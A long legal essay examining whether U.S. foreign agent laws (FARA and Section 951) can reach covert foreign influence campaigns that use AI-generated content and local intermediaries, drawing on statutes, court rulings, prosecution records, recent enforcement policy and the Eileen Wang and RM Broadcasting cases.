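# Can foreign agent laws reach AI-scaled covert influence that works through local intermediaries?

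## What foreign agent laws require, and how covert content reaches an audience

Foreign agent laws require people who work for a foreign government or other foreign sponsor to tell the authorities of the country where they do that work. The United States relies mainly on two such laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires agents who try to influence American policy or opinion to join a public register, report their activities and label what they publish. Section 951 of the federal criminal code requires individuals who operate under a foreign government's direction or control to notify the Attorney General beforehand. FARA calls the government, party, company, organisation or person an agent works for the "foreign principal".

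Both laws require disclosure and leave the speech lawful. A registered agent may keep praising the foreign principal's policies, but failing to register is illegal even if everything the agent publishes is true. Congress passed FARA because it was alarmed by Nazi propaganda, after a House committee heard evidence that foreign governments and political groups were funding people in the United States to spread their views. Registration was meant to show Americans who was paying for a message so they could judge it accordingly. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Barry, 2026) quotes the committee's hope that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, and its assurance that the bill did not prohibit propaganda.

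That remedy works only if someone within reach of American law can name the sponsor and is required to do so. A covert influence operation is a campaign that tries to sway opinion or policy while hiding who is behind it, and its organisers try to ensure that no one meets both conditions.

### The chain from sponsor to audience

A foreign sponsor usually passes money and instructions to a contractor, who has content produced and finds a local intermediary to put it before an audience. Suppose a foreign ministry wants American farming towns to turn against a trade measure. It hires a consultancy in a third country, which keeps the ministry's name off later invoices. The consultancy commissions articles and short videos, then approaches someone in the United States who can publish them, such as a marketing firm, a small news site, a commentator with a following, or a campaign group. Readers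 see the material under a name they already know. Some local intermediaries know where the work comes from, while others are unwitting.

The Justice Department was addressing arrangements like this in September 2026, when it reminded the public of the penalties for unregistered agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes the department's list of methods: "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding".

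AI can replace people at some of these links but not others. Content production is the easiest to automate. A language model can draft an article, rewrite it in forty local versions, translate it and write the headline, so a few people can produce what once took a newsroom. Models can also do much of the contractor's routine work, such as writing pitches to editors, running social media accounts, answering replies and tracking which stories an outlet picks up. But someone still has to take the sponsor's money and account for it.

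Replacing the local intermediary is harder. An operator can fill an invented local news site with generated stories, or have a model play an invented commentator, and may then need nobody in the target country. But a model cannot generate the trust that a real newspaper or political group has built over years, which is usually why the sponsor wanted an intermediary. The sponsor still decides to run the campaign and funds it. Automated accounts can make an audience look bigger than it is, but the sponsor still has to reach real people to change their opinions.

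These differences matter because FARA's duties fall on a "person", which the Act defines as an individual or some combination of individuals, such as a company. A language model is not a person in this sense, so it has no duties under the Act. If an American marketing firm puts five writers on a foreign principal's campaign, the firm must register and the writers must generally file short forms. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only clerical and similar staff are exempt. If the firm uses a model instead, it must still register, but there are five fewer people who must file forms and who could testify about the campaign.

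### The elements of FARA

A FARA violation requires a foreign principal, an agent, a covered activity, conduct within the United States and the absence of any applicable exemption. The Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* sets out the definitions in full, and almost all of them are broad.

A foreign principal can be a foreign government or political party, a company with its principal place of business abroad, or a person outside the United States, unless that person is an American citizen domiciled in the United States. The consultancy in the example is therefore a foreign principal even if no one has traced its money to a government. When the principal is abroad, the Act also allows the government to prove its case without proving the principal's specific identity. This lowers the burden of attribution, the finding that a particular person, organisation or state is behind an operation,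 because investigators who can show that orders came from some foreign principal do not have to establish which one.

An agent is someone who acts as the principal's representative or employee, or in any other capacity at the "order, request, or under the direction or ..." of the principal. A contract and a fee are strong evidence of agency, but the Act requires neither, according to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2018), a law firm's guide revised in March 2026.

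The order can also come through a go-between, if a foreign principal supervises, directs, controls, or pays wholly or in major part for any of the go-between's activities, and the agent's own work serves the foreign principal. On its face, the word "any" means that one state-funded campaign could be enough, even at a contractor with many ordinary clients. The clause matters mainly when the contractor is American, because a foreign contractor already counts as a foreign principal. A note in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* records that Congress was thinking of indirect control when it rewrote this definition in 1966. The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended*, treat the funded go-between as a foreign principal itself.

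The government used the clause against a newspaper long before automated content. In August 1976 the Attorney General sued the publisher of *The Irish People*, a New York weekly, to make it register. According to the government in *Attorney General of United States v. Irish People* (1984), the paper was an agent of the Irish Northern Aid Committee, an American group that was itself the registered agent of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The alleged chain resembled a modern one, with a sponsor abroad, a go-between that controlled and partly financed the outlet, and a local paper with its own readers. The two sides were still arguing over the paper's status eight years after the complaint.

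The Act covers political activities; work as a public relations counsel, publicity agent, information-service employee or political consultant; raising or handing out money; and representing the principal before American officials. The most important categories for placed content are political activities and work as a publicity agent. Work counts as "political activities" only if the person intends or believes that it will influence officials or some section of the public, whether on American policy or on a foreign government's interests. The definition of "publicity agent" requires no such intent or belief. It covers anyone who directly or indirectly publishes "information or matter of any kind". Read literally, that includes a site owner who runs supplied copy just to fill a page, though the Act excludes American-owned news outlets that no foreign principal funds or directs. Covington's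 guide says the Justice Department has narrowed some of these categories by reading the "political activities" requirement into them, though the statute doesn't require it to keep doing so.

The agent must also act "within the United States". The Justice Department reads these words broadly for online work. Its FARA Unit, which runs the register, refused in a 2017 advisory opinion to accept that people physically outside the country fall outside the Act, and another opinion relied on a company's platform being "clearly viewable in the United States". No federal court has ruled on that reading, according to the same guide. Barry lists the territorial requirement and the difficulty of proving agency among the reasons the Act is poorly suited to foreign digital misinformation. I think Barry's view is the safer one for an operation with no American participant, because even if the department's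 reading holds, a duty to register has little effect on a contractor who never enters the country.

Finally, the Act exempts diplomats, lawyers who represent a disclosed client in official proceedings, and agents who work for private foreign principals and have registered as lobbyists under a separate law. It also exempts private commerce, humanitarian fundraising, and religious, academic and artistic work. Anyone who claims an exemption has to prove that it applies. Academic work loses the exemption once it becomes political, and registering as a lobbyist does not exempt an agent whose work mainly benefits a foreign government or political party.

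A marketing firm that had placed articles for a foreign client would probably claim a commercial exemption. One covers "private and nonpolitical" trade. A broader one, under the regulations in the eCFR, covers even political activities if they directly further a foreign company's genuine business. This broader exemption does not apply if a foreign government directs the activities or if they directly promote a foreign government's political interests. The government may therefore well need to show a state's involvement to defeat the exemption, even though it doesn't need to show this to classify the firm as an agent.

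These boundaries may soon change. In January 2025, the Justice Department proposed replacing the broader commercial exemption with a test of whose interest the work predominantly serves. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that, according to an official notice of August 2026, the department was considering a final rule with many, but not all, of its proposals. The notice said the rule would widen exemptions that corporations and law firms use, but gave no date for publishing it.

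FARA can be enforced through civil or criminal proceedings. The FARA Unit often begins with a letter of inquiry, and the Attorney General can then ask a court to order the person to register or to stop acting as an agent. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, which in American law usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (the Act sets the fine at $10,000, but a general sentencing statute raises it). Labelling offences and a few others carry up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

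An unwitting intermediary might therefore have to register under a literal reading of the Act without having committed a crime. A civil suit to compel registration suits that situation better than prosecution, but it may come too late. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not force the businessman Steve Wynn to register after his alleged work for China had ended. A six-week campaign before an election could end before a civil suit succeeds, and courts bound by that ruling could not then order registration.

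### How far a "request" reaches

"Request" is the broadest word in FARA's definition of an agent. Read literally, it would make anyone who did what a foreigner asked an agent. The leading attempt to narrow it is *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

The Irish Northern Aid Committee registered in 1971 under threat of enforcement, but it named a committee in Belfast as its foreign principal. The government sued to make it name the IRA. Irish Northern Aid replied that it could not be an agent unless the IRA controlled it, which is the ordinary common-law test of agency. The court disagreed. Common law requires control because an agent can bind the principal to contracts and debts. FARA is meant to disclose relationships the public ought to know about, and a request can create such a relationship without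 control.

The judges then limited what they had accepted. They wrote that a "request" falls "somewhere between a command and a plea", and that two circumstances help to identify one. The first is whether the principal singled out the people it asked. Americans who sent food and money to Italian earthquake victims did not become agents of Italy, because the appeal had gone out to a large community at once. The second is how specific the requested action was. A general call for political support is less likely to count than an instruction to follow a particular course of conduct.

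Singling someone out is not conclusive, though. In a footnote, the court considered a congressman who hears Turkish officials make their case during a visit and supports their policies when he gets home. It treated this as independent action that happens to benefit a foreign government.

The opinion leaves much open because the government's evidence, much of it letters from the committee's own files, was so one-sided that the committee lost without a trial, and the court never had to decide a close case. The Justice Department tried to fill the gap in May 2020 with *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, which reads "request" as implying some power on the principal's side or some sense of obligation on the agent's. The guidance also adds to the court's two circumstances: whether there is payment or coercion, whether the work fits the person's own interests and sincere opinions, and whether the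 two sides have a continuing relationship. Agreeing with a foreign government does not by itself make someone an agent, and the guidance notes that the First Amendment protects Americans who express such agreement. Unfortunately, it expressly does not address the scope of the go-between clause, which is the clause that best fits a layered operation.

The department has not always clearly applied the narrower reading. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, a digest from a group that follows laws on non-profits, describes a March 2024 opinion about an American organisation that planned to obtain material from a foreign government office and spread it on social media. The organisation denied acting at any foreign government's order or request, but the department told it to register. Redactions hide most of the facts, so it is hard to know how much weight the denial deserved.

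Most paid placement easily meets the Irish Northern Aid test. A contractor who sends a particular site owner a finished article, with a fee and a publication date, has singled out both the person and the action. A sponsor that fills social media with arguments and hopes sympathetic Americans will repeat them has singled out neither, and those who repeat them are not agents. Automated outreach falls awkwardly between these cases. A sponsor can use a model to write to ten thousand small publishers, addressing each by name, mentioning last week's front page and requesting one specific story. Each message looks like a request to an identifiable person, but the mailing as a whole looks like the general appeal that the court wanted to exclude. The 1982 opinion does not resolve this, so the answer would probably depend on the other circumstances in the 2020 guidance, above all money.

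### Section 951

Section 951 comes from a June 1917 law and is much shorter. The U.S. Code's *Agents of foreign governments* defines an agent as an individual who agrees to work in the United States under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or one of its officials. It is a crime to act as one without first notifying the Attorney General. The section does not use the word "request", although courts have treated "direction" as a looser link than "control".

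Section 951 does not list the activities it covers. Placing an article can violate it as readily as collecting military information, though Wiley Rein notes that the cases generally involve espionage-like or clandestine conduct. The Attorney General must send a copy of each notice to the Secretary of State, but the section does not require publication. It therefore requires disclosure only to the government, while FARA also requires disclosure to the reader.

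| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as principal | Foreign government, party, company, organisation or person | Foreign government or official |
| Who can be the agent | Individual or organisation | Individual |
| Mental state | Wilful violation for a conviction; not needed for a civil order | Must have agreed to operate under direction or control; the text does not say "willfully" |
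| Maximum penalty | Five years and $250,000; six months and $5,000 for lesser offences | Ten years and a fine |
| Route | Civil or criminal | Criminal |

A FARA registration that contains the required details also counts as notice under Section 951, according to FindLaw's *Form of notification*. But a Section 951 notice does not satisfy FARA, as CustomsMobile's *Relation to other statutes* shows.

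Section 951 is harder than FARA to apply to a chain of contractors. Under FARA, prosecutors need to trace the chain only to the foreign consultancy, but under Section 951 they must connect an individual's agreement to a government or its officials. An unwitting intermediary who thinks the client is a private firm has not obviously agreed to any government's direction.

The statute also exempts anyone engaged in a "legal commercial transaction", which the regulations, as FindLaw reproduces them, define to include the sale of any service that federal or state law does not prohibit. A publicist with an ordinary contract to place articles might try to use this exception. It does not cover agents of Cuba, or of any other country that the President has reported to Congress as a national security threat for this purpose. Until 1993 the statute also named the Soviet Union and several of its allies.

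## The American prosecution record

The government brought its first FARA case in 1939, against three propagandists who worked for the Soviet Union. According to FARA.us, a reference site on the Act, two years later it indicted the American aviator Laura Ingalls, who had taken a salary from the German embassy to argue against entering the Second World War. By the site's count, the government brought 19 criminal cases against 61 people and organisations in the wartime years, and 12 more cases by 1966.

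Prosecutors then almost stopped using the Act. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General for the National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks* reports seven criminal prosecutions between the 1966 amendments and 2016. FARA.us lists eight for roughly the same period, perhaps because it includes cases in which defendants charged under FARA pleaded to an offence under another law. By 2014 active registrations had fallen 60 per cent from their peak in the late 1980s.

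The revival of FARA enforcement began with a 2016 audit, in which the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the department had no strategy for FARA and that its lawyers and the FBI disagreed about how to enforce it. Hickey, who took up his post shortly before the report, said the FARA Unit had relied on voluntary requests for information, which many recipients answered incompletely or misleadingly. One political consultant denied having any relevant documents, but investigators with a search warrant later found them. The department started using subpoenas more readily, while the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election charged several political consultants. In October 2017 the FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force, so these investigations no longer had to compete with espionage cases for agents.

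FARA.us lists four resolved criminal cases from 2018 and twelve since. Several of the twelve are based on Section 951 or on Section 219, a related law that bars federal officials from work that would require registration under FARA.

### Mostly lobbying, seldom publishing

Most of the prominent defendants since 2016 had approached officials privately. The outcomes below come from FARA.us, the Justice Department's *Recent Cases* and two law firm reviews, Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* and Saul Ewing's *2025 Annual Review* (2026). Later news reports supplement these for 2026.

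| Main conduct | Defendant and alleged sponsor | What prosecutors alleged | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying or access | Paul Manafort; Ukraine's former government | Unregistered lobbying | Conspiracy, including to violate FARA | Guilty plea, 2018; later pardon |
| Lobbying or access | Elliott Broidy; Malaysian financier Jho Low | Pressing the White House over an embezzlement investigation | FARA conspiracy | Guilty plea, 2020; pardon, 2021 |
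| Lobbying or access | Pras Michel; Low and China | Lobbying to end the same investigation and return a Chinese dissident | FARA conspiracy, acting as an unregistered agent, witness tampering | Conviction, 2023; 14-year sentence, November 2025 |
| Lobbying or access | Senator Robert Menendez; Egypt | Taking bribes to use his office for Egypt's benefit | Bribery, Section 219 conspiracy | Conviction, 2024 |
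| Lobbying or access | Representative Henry Cuellar; Azerbaijan | Taking bribes to influence American policy | Bribery, Section 219 | Dismissal of Section 219 counts, August 2025; pardon, December 2025 |
| Lobbying or access | Linda Sun; China | Steering New York governors' meetings and statements | FARA, bribery | Mistrial, December 2025; retrial due January 2027 |
| Lobbying or access | David Rivera and Esther Nuhfer; Venezuela | Lobbying Congress and the White House | FARA, money laundering | Conviction, May 2026 |
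| Mixed | Bijan Rafiekian; Turkey | Covert campaign against an exiled cleric | Section 951, conspiracy over a false FARA filing | Conviction, 2019; order for a new trial; dismissal, 2023 |
| Mixed | Thomas Barrack; United Arab Emirates | Passing on information, placing favourable language | Section 951 | Acquittal, November 2022 |
| Mixed | Kaveh Afrasiabi; Iran | Lobbying, articles, television appearances | FARA | Pardon in a prisoner swap |
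| Mixed | Sue Mi Terry; South Korea | Arranging access, sharing information, writing articles | FARA | Deferred prosecution, October 2026 |
| Mixed | Omali Yeshitela and three others; Russia | Political agitation and propaganda | Section 951 conspiracy | Conviction, 2024; appeal ruling, 2026 |
| Publishing | Barry Bennett and Douglas Watts; Qatar | Hidden publicity campaign against Saudi Arabia | FARA, false statements | Deferred prosecution, 2024 |
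| Publishing | Two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT | Secretly financing an American video company | FARA, money laundering | Indictment, 2024 |
| Publishing | Eileen Wang, a former California mayor; China | Posting website content at China's direction | Section 951 | Plea agreement, 2026 |

The Justice Department's list runs to October 2024 and describes 19 criminal matters, including deferred prosecutions. Producing content for the public was the main activity in only two, the RT indictment and the Bennett and Watts case. In about eight others it accompanied lobbying, recruitment or information gathering, and it barely featured in the remaining nine. Even a case with a publishing charge may have been mainly about something else. Pierre Girgis pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to label material he distributed for Egypt, but prosecutors had first accused him of tracking opponents of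 Egypt's president.

None of these charges depended on AI-generated content. Neither FARA nor Section 951 makes the way someone produced a text part of the offence, so prosecutors would gain little by proving that a model wrote it. In the Bennett and Watts case, Bennett's lobbying firm had registered as an agent of Qatar's embassy, but he and Watts set up a separate company, Yemen Watch, which the firm left out of its filings. Yemen Watch ran a $773,000 campaign of social media posts, opinion articles, direct mail and a documentary series. Even if a model had drafted all of it, prosecutors would still have relied on the payments and the missing disclosures.

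### How the contested cases ended

Rivera's case was the government's clearest recent win. Prosecutors said his consulting firm signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, and that he and Nuhfer then met American officials, without revealing the arrangement, to improve relations with the Venezuelan government. Prosecutors also presented coded messages between the two. After a five-week trial, a Miami jury convicted both on 1 May 2026. The jury could consider a contract, large payments and identifiable meetings, but a campaign of small payments through several contractors would leave much less evidence.

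Michel's 14-year sentence may make FARA's penalties look harsher than they are. A jury had also convicted him over illegal campaign contributions and witness tampering, and a FARA violation alone carries at most five years.

Barrack's acquittal is more discouraging for anyone hoping to prosecute placed content. He was an outside adviser to a presidential campaign, and later to senior officials. Prosecutors alleged that he inserted praise for the United Arab Emirates into the candidate's speech, sent a draft to a co-conspirator for senior Emirati officials to see, and sought those officials' talking points for his national press appearances. The acquittal suggests that prosecutors need more than an exchange of wording to be confident of a conviction. Because jurors do not explain their verdicts, it does not establish that supplied talking points can never amount to direction.

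Linda Sun was a senior aide in the New York governor's office. Prosecutors said she discouraged one governor from mentioning China's treatment of the Uyghurs in a video, blocked invitations from Taiwanese officials and received expensive benefits in return. Her lawyers said her job was to act as a liaison to Chinese Americans and to steer governors away from contentious subjects. The jury could not agree on any count, including the bribery counts, so the mistrial of 22 December 2025 was not simply a rejection of the FARA case. A new trial is due to begin with jury selection on 18 January 2027.

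A local editor or commentator could offer a defence much like Sun's. Someone who already opposed a trade measure would say that the sponsor's article matched their own opinion, and this might be true. Prosecutors would then need evidence that the person acted on a request, such as an instruction the person followed against their own inclination.

Rafiekian's firm registered late under FARA and named a Dutch company as its only foreign principal. Prosecutors said Turkish officials had approved the budget and received updates through an intermediary. A jury convicted Rafiekian, but the trial judge found the evidence insufficient. An appeals court reinstated the verdict, the judge then ordered a new trial, and the government eventually dropped the case. The litigation took four years and involved only one intermediary, which suggests that cases with several may be even harder to prosecute.

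The Terry case could have tested how FARA applies to published opinion. Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at American think tanks, faced charges of acting for South Korea's intelligence service. Mayer Brown (2024) reported an allegation that her articles in the American and South Korean press used phrases the South Korean government had supplied. The indictment also accused her of passing on non-public information and arranging access to American officials. Her lawyer said she was working as an independent scholar and had harshly criticised the Seoul government.

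On 13 October 2026 prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for a year and then drop it if Terry complied with conditions, including limits on her contacts with the South Korean government. The deal avoided a trial due to start on 27 October, according to Korea Pro's *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington* (2026), so no jury will now decide whether her articles were her own work or South Korea's. Terry admitted no wrongdoing. She did acknowledge sharing notes from a 2022 meeting with State Department officials and accepting handbags, restaurant meals and $37,000 for her policy programme, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026). Prosecutors gave no reason for the deal beyond the interests of both sides, according to ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst accused of aiding South Korean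 intelligence* (2026).

### Civil enforcement and the *Wynn* ruling

Publishers are more likely to receive a letter from the FARA Unit than an indictment. After American intelligence agencies described RT and the Russian radio service Sputnik as part of a state propaganda machine in January 2017, the Justice Department advised their American agents to register. Hickey said the most important factors in such cases were whether the foreign principal was a government or political party and whether it controlled the content. Officials also considered whether editors in the United States or at headquarters made the final decision. Hickey gave priority to cases with a wide "gap between appearances and reality".

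The unit has continued to apply FARA to state media. Mayer Brown describes an October 2024 opinion in which the unit told the American subsidiary of a foreign state-owned broadcaster to register, even though the subsidiary had promised cultural and educational programming without politics. The unit knew who owned that company, but it may never send a letter to a small news site whose sponsor is hidden.

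Only a judge can compel registration, and the Justice Department seldom asks for such an order. In 2023 it won a default judgment against a registered organisation that had failed to file required statements and pay fees. But when it told AJ+, an affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days, AJ+ did not register and the department did not sue, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*.

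The 2024 ruling in *Attorney General v. Wynn* narrowed the civil route by barring courts from ordering agents to register after their work has ended. The department alleged that Steve Wynn had passed on to President Trump the Chinese government's wish to have a Chinese national removed from the United States. It sued Wynn in May 2022 after he declined to register, and a district judge dismissed the suit that October.

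The appeals court upheld the dismissal, relying partly on *United States v. McGoff*, an earlier criminal case in which it had held that the five-year limit for bringing FARA charges runs from the agent's last act for the foreign principal. If an unregistered agent's duty continued indefinitely, so would the offence, and the five years would never begin. *Wynn* applied similar reasoning to civil suits. The court refused to rehear *Wynn* in December 2024. Other circuits do not have to follow the ruling, though Saul Ewing expects it to remain influential.

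After *Wynn*, prosecutors can still charge wilful violators, but an unwitting site owner who has stopped running a sponsor's articles may face neither a charge nor an order to register. Readers might then never see an official disclosure of the sponsor, even if investigators later identified it.

Prosecutors can also use deferred prosecution agreements. FARA.us' *DOJ Announces New Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Fines* describes them as a possible "third way" to secure a penalty when civil enforcement is no longer available. Under such agreements, Bennett paid $100,000 and agreed to correct his firm's filings, and Watts paid $25,000. Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists FARA Violations* calls these agreements exceedingly rare in national security cases. They also depend on a credible threat of prosecution, so they are of little use against an unwitting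 intermediary.

### Enforcement policy since 2025

On 5 February 2025 the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued a memo disbanding the Foreign Influence Task Force. In it, she told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The FARA Unit was to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. Her stated reasons were to free resources and end the "weaponization" of prosecutions.

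This policy is poorly suited to covert publishing. The memo discouraged criminal charges for paying a local site to run articles, because such payments seldom resemble traditional espionage. It also shifted the work to civil enforcement, which *Wynn* had weakened only months earlier. The FBI also lost the group that had supplied many of the department's foreign influence investigations.

Prosecutors applied the memo unevenly. They cited it in asking a court to dismiss the Section 219 counts against Cuellar, and the judge agreed in August 2025 but let the government refile them. President Trump later pardoned Cuellar and his wife on the remaining charges. But the department continued with the Michel, Rivera and Sun cases, which all concerned lobbying or official access. When Michel's lawyer argued at sentencing that nobody would bring such a FARA case any more, the prosecutor disagreed. Mayer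 Brown suggests that the department cares less about espionage than about work for a foreign government, especially an adversary, and secret conduct by government employees.

Law firms draw different conclusions from this record. Saul Ewing describes 2025 as a year of reduced enforcement, with no significant new FARA prosecutions. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage describe an increasingly aggressive department in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, citing Rivera's conviction, Michel's sentence and Wang's plea agreement. Saul Ewing's view is more convincing for FARA itself, since prosecutors had charged Rivera and Michel well before Bondi's memo. Wang's agreement is stronger evidence that publishing can still lead to a criminal case, at least under Section 951 and when the sponsor is China.

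On 25 September 2025, Trump issued NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directed FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate possible FARA violations by non-governmental organisations, Americans living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties. Bondi's memo had limited FARA prosecutions to certain types of conduct, but NSPM-7 directed investigators towards certain types of people and organisations. Saul Ewing reported in May 2026 that no FARA prosecutions had yet resulted from NSPM-7.

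The Justice Department's notice of 16 September 2026 added to the uncertainty. It warned that both Americans and foreigners can be prosecuted for acting as undisclosed agents, while acknowledging First Amendment protections. The passages quoted in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* name no target, and Wiley Rein treats the notice as a general reminder that might precede more enforcement. Aaron and Hickey (2026) billed the announcement as "unusual" in a podcast episode about it, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*

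Mills (2026), in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, gives a more alarming account, writing that the administration was threatening critics of AI and data centres with criminal liability if officials judged that their activities furthered foreign propaganda. Mills also reports that Senator Tom Cotton and House Republicans had opened investigations into alleged Chinese influence on opposition to AI infrastructure. Those investigations make the concern understandable, but the evidence that the notice was aimed at these critics is weak. Mills dates the threat to the week of 25 September, more than a week after the notice, and may be describing other statements as well.

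The latest Section 951 indictments allege conduct much closer to espionage than to publishing. On 18 November 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian national. According to the department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), recruiters reached him through Telegram, and he entered the United States illegally that summer to follow employees of a Silicon Valley defence company that had helped Ukraine. An FBI official said he used tracking devices and false identities. The charges also include interstate stalking and identity document fraud.

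On 1 December a grand jury in Michigan indicted Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, on charges of acting as an agent of China from about 2022 to September 2026 and lying to federal agents. The Justice Department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) alleges that she met current and former American officials to obtain information for Chinese intelligence, using a Beijing think tank as cover. Both cases fit Bondi's instruction, and neither announcement alleges that the defendant published anything for an American audience.

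## Supplied articles and airtime: U.S. News Center and RM Broadcasting

Eileen Wang's case was mainly about publishing. From late 2020 until 2022, she and Yaoning "Mike" Sun, then her fiancé, ran U.S. News Center, a website presented as a news source for Chinese Americans near Los Angeles. Both have pleaded guilty under Section 951 to acting as agents of China without notifying the Attorney General. They took instructions from Chinese officials, many sent in private messages. RM Broadcasting, a Florida company that put Russian state radio on the air in Washington, had a signed contract, and in 2019 a federal judge ruled that the contract made it an agent under FARA.

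### From a WeChat message to the website

The Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent* describes two articles cited in Wang's plea agreement. In June 2021 a Chinese official sent ready-made articles to Wang and several other people over the messaging app WeChat. One was a Los Angeles Times essay by a Chinese official, denying that there was genocide or forced labour in Xinjiang, the region where human rights groups have reported the persecution of Uyghurs. Wang posted it on her site within minutes and replied with a link. The others in the chat did the same, and the official who had sent the articles wrote, "So fast, thank you everyone."

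In August, Wang and three other members of the chat ran another article on their sites, and the official thanked them for their "reporting". The official then asked Wang to leave out the name of a company, according to Michigan Public's *An LA-area mayor acted as an agent for China*. Wang made the edit and sent a link to the new version, followed by a screenshot showing that the article had been viewed 15,128 times. The official replied "Great!" and Wang answered, "Thank you leader."

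Anyone could read the June essay in the Los Angeles Times. An editor who found it there, agreed with it and reposted it unprompted would have violated neither FARA nor Section 951. The case against Wang therefore rested much more on the messages around the articles than on the articles themselves.

Fast posting alone is weak evidence of direction, because small sites often run free copy without much thought. The edit is stronger evidence, because Wang cut a detail at an official's request and then reported back that she had done it, which is more than a newspaper does when it corrects a story after a source complains. The link, the screenshot and the word "leader" also suggest that she felt answerable to the official.

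A message from November 2021 makes it very hard to see Wang as an unwitting intermediary. She asked John Chen, whom prosecutors describe as a high-level member of Chinese intelligence, to post an article from her site. When he hesitated, she insisted, "This is what the Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants to send."

When President Tsai Ing-wen of Taiwan visited Southern California in April 2023, Sun asked an official at the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles to approve an article about the visit before publication on the website, according to the Justice Department's *Political Operative Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison*.

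Wang also admitted that she had been in the United States at the time, had not notified the Attorney General, and had not told readers that Chinese officials were behind some of the content. Section 951 does not require a label for readers, so that last admission mattered as evidence of concealment. Prosecutors had unusually few links to prove because officials wrote to the site's operator directly, not through a consultancy. The department's account of Wang's plea also mentions no payment for the articles.

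The other site owners in the chat are a harder case. They received the same text and posted it just as quickly, but the announcement doesn't name them or mention any charges against them. Under FARA, the official's message looks like a "request" as the court in the Irish Northern Aid case understood the term, because the official asked a few chosen people to do one particular thing. But Section 951 requires an agreement to take a government's direction, and someone in the chat might have posted the essay simply because they liked it. The announcement describes the requested edit and the view count only for Wang, so it gives little basis for judging what the others had agreed to.

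### The pleas and the sentences

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2025 and is serving a four-year sentence. That sentence is a poor guide to what a publisher might expect, because the website was a small part of what he did. He advised Wang's successful 2022 campaign for the Arcadia city council, and told Chinese officials that he had "orchestrated and organized my team" to win it. He sent the consulate real-time updates on Tsai's movements and photographs of protesters. He also asked the Chinese government for $80,000 to fund a demonstration at a Fourth of July parade in Washington. Prosecutors called him Chen's right-hand man. Chen received 20 months in 2024 for acting as a Chinese agent and conspiring to bribe a public official.

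Wang had become mayor of Arcadia, a city of about 53,000 people, through the council's rotation. She resigned on 11 May 2026, when the Justice Department announced the charge and her plea agreement, and pleaded guilty on 29 May. Her lawyers said, according to 10News, that she had acted in a personal capacity and been led astray by her "trust and love for apparently the wrong person." The city manager said the conduct stopped after she was sworn in to the council in December 2022. She faces up to ten years in prison and, according to Newsday, three years of supervised release. The court set sentencing for 6 October 2026, but published coverage does not give the outcome. Her sentence would show better than Sun's how severely courts treat covert publishing.

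Because both defendants pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide how much supplied copy an editor can accept before it amounts to direction.

### A contract to broadcast without changes

RM Broadcasting bought and resold radio airtime. In November 2017 it signed a services agreement with Rossiya Segodnya, the Russian state-owned news agency that produces Sputnik's radio programmes. The Justice Department's *Court Finds RM Broadcasting Must Register as a Foreign Agent* explains that RM had to arrange for those programmes to air on 1390 AM, a station in the Washington area, and could not alter them. The deal covered almost the whole schedule, apart from hourly station identifications. CBS News' *DC-Area Radio Station Told To Register As Russian Agent* (2019) reports that it was to run until 2021.

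The FARA Unit told RM in June 2018 that it had to register. RM sued for a declaration that it did not, and the Justice Department responded with a counterclaim, its first civil enforcement action under FARA since 1991. In *RM Broadcasting, LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Robin Rosenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled for the department on 7 May 2019. She decided the case on the pleadings, without a trial, relying on the two sides' written claims and the contract.

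RM's owner, Arnold Ferolito, contended that the deal "in no way created an agency relationship", according to WTOP's *Judge rules DC-based radio station register as Russian agent* (2019). In his view, the company simply resold airtime, but Rosenberg found that the contract required "much more", because RM had promised to broadcast the programmes unedited and had put itself under the agency's control. The company also argued that the station's licence holder did the broadcasting, but FARA covers people who publish "directly or indirectly". A clause disclaiming an agency relationship did not change the ruling, according to the Information Professionals Association's *Justice Department Wins Lawsuit Demanding Radio Station Register As Russian Agent*.

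According to FARA.us' *DOJ Wins First FARA Case Since 1991*, the judge added that RM would have been an agent even if it knew nothing about the programmes' content and had no wish to help Russia. This part of the ruling matters most for automated content, because a company that sells a foreign client a daily slot or a page on its site could still have to register even if it never looks at what the client puts there. But RM knew who its client was, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an intermediary must register when it doesn't know that its client is foreign.

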